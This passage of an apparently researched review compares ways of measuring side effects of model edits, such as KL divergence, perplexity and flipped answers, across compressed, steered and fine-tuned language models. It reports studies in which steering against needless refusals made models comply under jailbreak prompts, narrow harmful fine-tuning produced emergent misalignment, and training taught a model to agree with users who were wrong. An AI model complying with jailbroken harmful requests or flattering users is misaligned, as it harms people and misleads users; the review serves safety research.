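| 6-bit | 0.0055 | 96.0% | −0.01 points | 6.8 points | 6.4 points | 68 points |
| 4-bit | 0.031 | 91.9% | −0.60 points | 20 points | 12 points | 99 points |
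| 2-bit | 0.445 | 71.1% | −9.1 points | 87 points | 26 points | 100 points |

In the 6-bit version of the model, the mean change in probability is almost zero, yet one token's probability fell by 68 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL at that token was at least 0.94 nats, about 170 times the mean KL. In the 8-bit and 6-bit versions, the gains and losses are nearly symmetric, which the documentation attributes to added noise. In the 4-bit version, the losses are clearly larger, which suggests that the model's predictions got worse.

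Rounding can make the computed KL negative at some tokens, and these values cancel positive ones in the average. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* compares a small Qwen model with two 8-bit copies, using PyTorch's standard KL function in 16-bit arithmetic. The computed KL was negative at 30% of the tokens for one copy and 12% for the other. The negative values lowered the averages, which came out 19% and 4% too low.

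### Percentiles and the maximum

Reporting percentiles is the most direct way to look for a tail. The 99th percentile of KL is the value that 99% of tokens do not exceed. In the example with ten bad tokens, it is 0.001 nats, the same as the median, because those ten make up 0.1% of the corpus. The maximum, 8 nats, would reveal them.

Measuring more text can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the maximums of two edits are comparable only on the same tokens. The maximum can also be far above the mean when almost nothing has changed. llama.cpp's developers compared two copies of Llama 3 8B that store their weights in different 16-bit formats. Mean KL was 0.000025 nats, the 99th percentile was 0.00022, the 99.9th was 0.0008 and the maximum was 0.012, nearly 500 times the mean. The two copies agreed on the most probable token 99.7% of the time.

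The median is a poor check for rare damage because the size of the values in the tail doesn't affect it. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports an example with cross-entropy, in which small models learned from either a larger model's full next-token distribution or only its five most probable tokens. With only the top five, more tokens had a very low loss, but the share with a loss above 10 was 2.9%, compared with 0.6% with the full distribution.

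Nikolić and colleagues tested whether any of these summaries predicts quality better than the mean. The table gives each summary's rank correlation with the overall benchmark score across compressed versions of one Qwen model.

| Measure | All 28 versions | 17 versions closest to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | −0.72 | 0.00 |
| Median KL | −0.69 | +0.03 |
| 90th percentile of KL | −0.71 | +0.01 |
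| 99th percentile of KL | −0.75 | −0.11 |
| Same top token | +0.70 | −0.04 |

All five identify badly damaged versions, but none ranks the good ones. KL treats improvement and damage alike, and using percentiles doesn't change that. The near-identical results also suggest that compression raised KL across the whole distribution, so the tail added little information. Percentiles should be more useful for a steering vector that acts mainly on certain requests, because its tail could be very different from that of another edit with the same mean.

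### How often the top token changes

The share of positions where the edit changes the model's most probable token is easier to interpret than the average KL divergence. For a model that always outputs its most probable token, this share is how often the edit would change the next token, given the same preceding text.

Perplexity can stay the same when an edit changes which token the model ranks first. Suppose the unedited model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and an edit swaps the first two. If the third token comes next in the text, perplexity doesn't change, because that token's probability is still 0.25. *Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen at every position, so two models with practically the same perplexity may never choose the same token.

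Perplexity is more informative on text that the unedited model generated by always picking its most probable token. Where the edited model would pick a different token, it gives the original one a probability of at most one half, so its surprise (negative log probability) is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The share of changed tokens therefore can't exceed the edited model's average surprise divided by 0.69. If the average is 0.1 nats, the edited model would pick a different token at most about 14% of the time.

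Even a small share of differing tokens matters in a long answer. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a lightly compressed copy on 15 prompts. The two agreed on 96.1% to 99.6% of tokens per prompt, with a median of 98.2%. If disagreements were independent, two models with 98.2% agreement would write the same 400-token answer less than once in a thousand tries. Felicio found that disagreements cluster, so the true chance is higher. Deiseroth and colleagues propose counting how many tokens pass before the first disagreement, since everything after it may differ.

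Mean total variation across positions predicts the share of changed tokens well. Across Felicio's compressed and perturbed models, the share was typically 1.05 times the mean total variation, and for 95% of the models the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. In Felicio's comparisons of models across different corpora, total variation ranked a pair wrongly in about 1% of cases, against 11% for KL. The prediction works because compression disturbs the logits much like random noise. A steering vector pushes the logits in a chosen direction, so the ratio may not hold for activation edits.

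The share of changed tokens misses an edit that raises a harmful token from 1% to 40% if another token is still the most likely, and it counts swaps between near-ties that hardly matter. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic made the top two tokens tie exactly at about 1% of Felicio's positions, and at up to 6% for some models and corpora.

The share of changed tokens also doesn't measure how much each change affects accuracy. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL, 0.10 nats on GSM8K, and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33 points and the other raised it by 5.

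### KL by type of token

Grouping KL by token can show what kind of decision an edit disturbs. Lotfi and colleagues measured KL at each position, then averaged it over all positions where the compressed model chose the same token. The average was highest for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for mathematical symbols and formatting. The compressed model expressed hesitation more often, but its calculations were much the same.

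They tested this interpretation by lowering the logits of 50 words that express hesitation. Reasoning became 12% to 23% shorter on average, with accuracy about the same or better. Lowering the logits of the 50 tokens with the lowest KL instead made reasoning up to 41% longer and reduced accuracy. The contrast is good evidence that the hesitation words contributed to the problem, which the KL averages alone could not establish.

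A token's average KL may also be high only because of where the token appears. "Sorry" usually comes at the start of a reply, where KL tends to be high for every token. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the average KL at the positions where the token occurs. If "Sorry" averages 2.3 nats and the positions where it occurs average 2.0, only 0.3 nats are specific to the word.

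Even in safety training, much of the KL can come from tokens with little bearing on safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classified the tokens on which two models diverged. Tokens related to risk, intent or a change of course made up 29% of the total and 48% of the KL, so function words and other stylistic tokens accounted for the other 52% of the KL.

### Text that the edited model writes

Measurements on fixed text can miss problems that arise only when the edited model generates its own text. The alternative is to let it write the answers, then compute reverse KL along them. Qi and colleagues did this for a chat model they had trained on 100 harmful examples. That training raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1.5% to 87.9%, and KL was again highest at the first few tokens. Because the model wrote these answers itself, the early peak can't come from another model's answers, which removes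 one doubt about the curves on fixed text.

Herbster and colleagues used a simpler measure, the cross-entropy of the steered model's replies under the unsteered model. If both models have the same prompt, its average equals the reverse KL plus the steered model's entropy. A low value can therefore mean that the steered model writes naturally or merely that it writes very predictable text.

Cross-entropy and KL can both miss repetition. Once a model has written the same sentence three times, the unedited model will probably also predict a fourth, so both measures can be low in the middle of a loop. Herbster and colleagues therefore measured repetition directly, as the share of four-token sequences and of sentences that had already appeared in earlier turns. Both shares rise naturally as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers used unsteered conversations as a baseline.

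## What behavioural tests find that general checks miss

A behavioural test scores what an edited model does, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or answers a question correctly. Some of the broadest behavioural tests of steered models used perplexity or benchmark scores, not KL, to check for general damage, so they show how much those checks can miss but not how much KL would have missed. The best direct comparisons of KL with behaviour come from compressed models, and compression is a less targeted change than steering.

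### Fewer needless refusals, more successful jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts, and they tested each part on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They checked whether each edit preserved general abilities, whether it preserved closely related behaviour, and whether it still preserved that behaviour under unfamiliar or hostile conditions.

One experiment compared five ways of steering the models to refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. Four add a vector: the difference between two average activations, the weights of a probe, a vector trained to make good answers more probable, and ReFT-r1, which combines the last two approaches. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, finds a direction for needless refusals, reduces its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and ablates the result.

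This design gave the edits a fair chance to be specific, because the training examples included refusals of harmful requests and Goyal and Daumé chose each vector's strength to widen the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. To test robustness, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers for safety.

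The first row below gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Edit | Compliance with harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference of means | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Probe weights | +10 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained vector | +4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
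| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +9 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

Partial orthogonalization barely changed either benchmark score or the model's response to plain harmful requests, but the model's safety under jailbreaks fell by almost half. It fell in all 20 combinations of model and edit, by 5 to 18 points in the three other models. The benchmark results are less precise than they look because each test had only 500 questions. Goyal and Daumé did not count the 7- and 8-point drops on MMLU as statistically significant.

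General checks clearly caught one bad edit, the trained vector in Qwen-7B, which lowered MMLU from 62% to 33% and raised perplexity from 3.8 to 16. But this edit also reduced safety under jailbreaks the least, by 5 points. A model that has lost its fluency may write fewer usable harmful answers, so the small loss isn't evidence that the edit was more specific. Still, the result shows that general damage and weakened safety don't always occur together.

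Goyal and Daumé suggest a cause. When they plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model comply with whatever looks harmless would also make it comply with disguised harmful requests. The plot fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

They did not measure KL, which is usually computed on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a corpus that contains no jailbreaks. Even on the jailbreak prompts, KL might have been too small to stand out. The difference of means lowered safety on those prompts by 28 points, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL over whole answers must average at least 2 · 0.28² = 0.16 nats. For a 300-token answer, that minimum is only 0.0005 nats per token.

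### Misleading context

The other experiment steered models to answer from a supplied text rather than from what they learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that the Arkansas Razorbacks won the 1994 college basketball championship, while the prompt contains a text in which Duke won. The steered model should answer "Duke" when given this text and still answer "Arkansas" when given no text. To test robustness, Goyal and Daumé supplied a related but irrelevant sentence about Kentucky's win in 1996.

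The table gives the percentage of expected answers before steering and the range across the five edits afterwards.

| Model | Follows the altered text | Correct with no text | Correct despite an irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen 7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama 3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma 2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

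Most of the edits again left benchmark scores nearly unchanged. The failure looks more like the intended effect applied too broadly than like random damage, since a model that relies more on any supplied text will also rely more on irrelevant text. But the scores only count exact matches with the right answer, so they don't show how often the steered models answered "Kentucky".

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

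Both of those experiments tested related behaviours that the researchers had picked in advance. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured how steering one behaviour changes each of 66 others. Their list includes empathy, thoroughness, the use of analogies and the detection of harmful intent. They studied Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in five steps:

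1. Compute a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, and keep those that reliably change the behaviour they are meant to change. This left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.
2. For each vector, find the widest range of strengths, both toward the behaviour and away from it, at which the text remains sound. Perplexity under the unsteered model may rise by at most 20%, and the text may not become too repetitive.
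3. Generate answers to 96 prompts at five strengths across that range, with four samples at each.
4. Have a separate model score every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the score as the strength changes. The average slope, multiplied by the width of the range, gives one entry in a matrix of side effects.

The general check was therefore perplexity on text generated by the steered model. A 20% rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase of 0.18 nats per token in cross-entropy, but the reverse KL could be higher if steering also made the text more predictable.

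Despite this check, 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. Steering each behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, measured from the strongest push away from the behaviour to the strongest push toward it. Going from no steering to full strength in one direction has only about half that effect. Some effects were much stronger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward clear explanations of policy raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points over the full range. In a small control experiment, random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

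A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Many vectors make answers either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and explanation. Some of these side effects are changes in style that a user might not mind.

The effects were often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting side effects, is the same in either order, so it can't predict two opposite effects. In tests on held-out behaviours, the best version of this shortcut explained at most 23% of the variation.

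Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast from unsteered text alone. They trained a probe r to recognize each behaviour at a later layer, and a matrix W to predict the activation at that layer from the one where steering acts. For a steering vector v, the predicted effect is

(Wv) · r

which measures how much of the push, once it has passed through the intervening layers, points toward the behaviour. Swapping the two behaviours changes both v and r, so the forecast can differ by direction.

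Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast predicted the right sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was much weaker at ranking side effects, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. The forecast can help researchers choose which behaviours to test, but it can't replace the tests. The judge model's errors also affect the forecast. A second model agreed closely with the judge, but one human rater's agreement with the judge met the researchers' standard on only four of 15 behaviours.

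### Flipped answers in compressed models

The strongest evidence that KL tracks behaviour comes from research on model compression. Dutta and colleagues counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after a model is compressed. If equal numbers change each way, accuracy stays the same. The table shows results on MMLU for the chat versions of Llama 2, compressed with the same software to 8 and 4 bits.

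| Model | Original accuracy | Change at 8 bits | Flips at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits | Flips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.2% | −0.3 points | 4.2% | −1.5 points | 10.7% |
| 13B | 53.5% | −0.1 points | 3.4% | −1.3 points | 8.1% |
| 70B | 63.2% | −0.6 points | 3.3% | −0.8 points | 5.7% |

Compressing the 70B model to 4 bits changed about 3.2% of answers from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right. These shares are close, even though each question has three wrong options and only one right one, because models are less sure of their wrong answers. The chosen option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, and about half of the wrong answers that changed became right.

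Ranking the compressed models by KL gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU. Dutta and colleagues computed KL on the benchmark's own answer options, so this is strong evidence that KL measures changed behaviour, but not yet that KL on unrelated text does.

Flips also seem to matter for longer answers, at least in large models. The six compressed versions of the 70B model scored 6.8 to 7.2 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.4 for the original, although none lost a full point on MMLU. When asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included one from 1954. Compressed versions of the 7B and 13B models showed no consistent loss, and some scored higher than the originals.

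One demonstration in the same work overstates the case against perplexity. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to a model's log-probabilities and reported that perplexity stayed at 5.70 while KL rose to 5.67. That is possible only if the noisy probabilities no longer sum to one. If they are rescaled to sum to one, noise that is independent of the text raises cross-entropy by the same amount as KL, on average, so a KL of 5.67 nats would multiply perplexity by about 290.

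### When a low KL predicts preserved behaviour

Nikolić and colleagues measured compressed models' KL on Wikipedia text and their behaviour on benchmarks for coding, maths, following instructions and using tools. The correlation between KL and changed answers was 0.94 for lightly compressed versions of Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral, a coding model. It also varied between tasks, from 0.91 for Qwen on using tools to 0.20 for Devstral on following instructions. KL on unrelated text can therefore predict how much a compressed model's behaviour has changed, but much better for some tasks than for others.

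One likely reason is that, as Felicio found, compression disturbs a model's predictions much as random noise does. When the two most likely tokens were nearly tied, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it. On average, the gap moved 92% to 100% as much as it did under random noise with the same KL. Such noise disturbs close decisions on any text, so the amount of disturbance on one text helps predict the amount on another. But the link between KL and changed tokens was looser on Python code than on the texts used to establish it.

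People making a targeted edit choose a direction that strongly changes one behaviour, and they often reject candidates that raise KL on ordinary text. Together, these choices weaken the connection that makes KL informative about compression. Felicio therefore warns against assuming that the results for compression also hold for fine-tuning.

Studies that measured both KL and behaviour have found that a targeted edit can have a low KL on unrelated text and still change behaviour considerably. Sadeghi and Becker's vector for "unknown" greatly increased "I don't know" answers despite its tiny KL on neutral sentences. That effect was intended, but in Siu and colleagues' tests, edits that passed the KL cut-off of 0.1 had sizeable unintended effects.

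Other studies also found harm that general checks missed. In *Steering Externalities*, vectors meant for harmless purposes weakened refusals. In Peleg and colleagues' SUITE tests, unlearning erased facts about the space shuttle while MMLU scores barely changed. KL on distant text would probably miss this kind of harm too, but these results don't count as failures of KL because neither study measured it on unrelated text.

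### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Research on harmful fine-tuning tests the same inference by forcing KL to stay low and observing how the model behaves. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harm confined to medicine. They added a penalty for KL divergence from the original model on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Of the seven methods they compared, this penalty and a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical task and behaving well on general questions, but neither removed the trade-off.

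Ordinary training on the same 300 examples did not help and made general behaviour slightly worse. This is surprising if the original model wrote the answers, because cross-entropy on its own text equals forward KL plus a constant, so the two kinds of training should have the same average effect. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection and asked who had written the answers. If they came from another source, ordinary training would teach the model to imitate that source, while the KL penalty would only preserve the model's own predictions. Azarbal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

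The protection depended on the choice of examples. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. To prevent this, the researchers used examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples looked promising overall, though results varied widely between runs. But across their methods, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on those problems.

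Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the KL penalty on the harmful training data itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers. A judge model then counted the trained model's misaligned replies to general questions and to questions from the same field as the training data.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
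|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty removed about 90% of the general misalignment, even though it applied only to text from one field. A constraint on KL can therefore protect behaviour on text unlike the text it covers. The penalty also removed 31% to 62% of the misalignment within the field, so part of its effect was to weaken the training. Each figure comes from a single run.

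In this study, the best defence for keeping a change narrow was to add a small number of ordinary examples to the otherwise unchanged training data. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. This kept misalignment on general questions below 1.5% and left the trained behaviour about as strong as without any defence. The method used no KL penalty, but it constrained the model on text outside the intended change, as KL-then-steer does by penalizing KL only on requests that steering shouldn't affect.

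Low KL during training may also protect only temporarily. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that the misalignment spreads after a little further training without the KL penalty.

### When a high KL does not mean harm

The KL penalty also blocked some useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on algebra problems in which symbols such as "+" and "×" had swapped meanings. It solved 30% to 38% of new problems after ordinary training, but at most 1% with the penalty. The original model would almost never have given the right answers, so the model could not learn them and keep its KL low. Learning something new doesn't always require such a large change in the model's outputs. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, it scored slightly higher with the penalty than without it (45% against 42%).

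Changes of style can raise KL as much as changes that matter. If a model begins its replies with "Certainly" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, an edit that swaps the two probabilities has a forward KL of 1.76 nats at the first token. An edit that cuts refusals at that token from 90% to 10% would have a forward KL of at least the same amount. The elaborate and terse answers in Ong and colleagues' study would probably also have a high KL relative to each other, though neither is worse.

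Even changes between right and wrong answers don't have to be harmful overall. On a benchmark of N questions, Nikolić and colleagues write the change in score as

(answers gained − answers lost) / N

while KL mainly tracks the sum of gains and losses. If 10 of 100 answers change, the score may rise by 10 points, fall by 10 or stay the same.

The four researchers also tested whether KL could identify individual bad answers. For five lightly compressed versions of Qwen, they computed KL along each response to a set of coding problems. KL was only 8% to 22% higher on problems the model failed than on those it passed. They then compared pairs of models on problems that exactly one of the two had solved. The model with the lower KL had solved the problem in only 42% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance. All four researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes compressed models,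 and one model in every pair was ByteShape's own.

A high enough KL is still a useful warning. Among the more heavily compressed models, its rank correlation with the overall benchmark score was −0.80 for Qwen and −0.94 for Devstral. The contrast with the lightly compressed models is less clear, because Nikolić and colleagues drew the boundary where the correlation below it was no longer statistically significant. With only 16 or 17 models in each of those groups, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The boundary also differed by model family, at a KL of 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. A KL of 0.05 on Wikipedia text would therefore place a compressed Qwen among the models closest to the original, but a compressed Devstral among those where a higher KL reliably meant a lower score.
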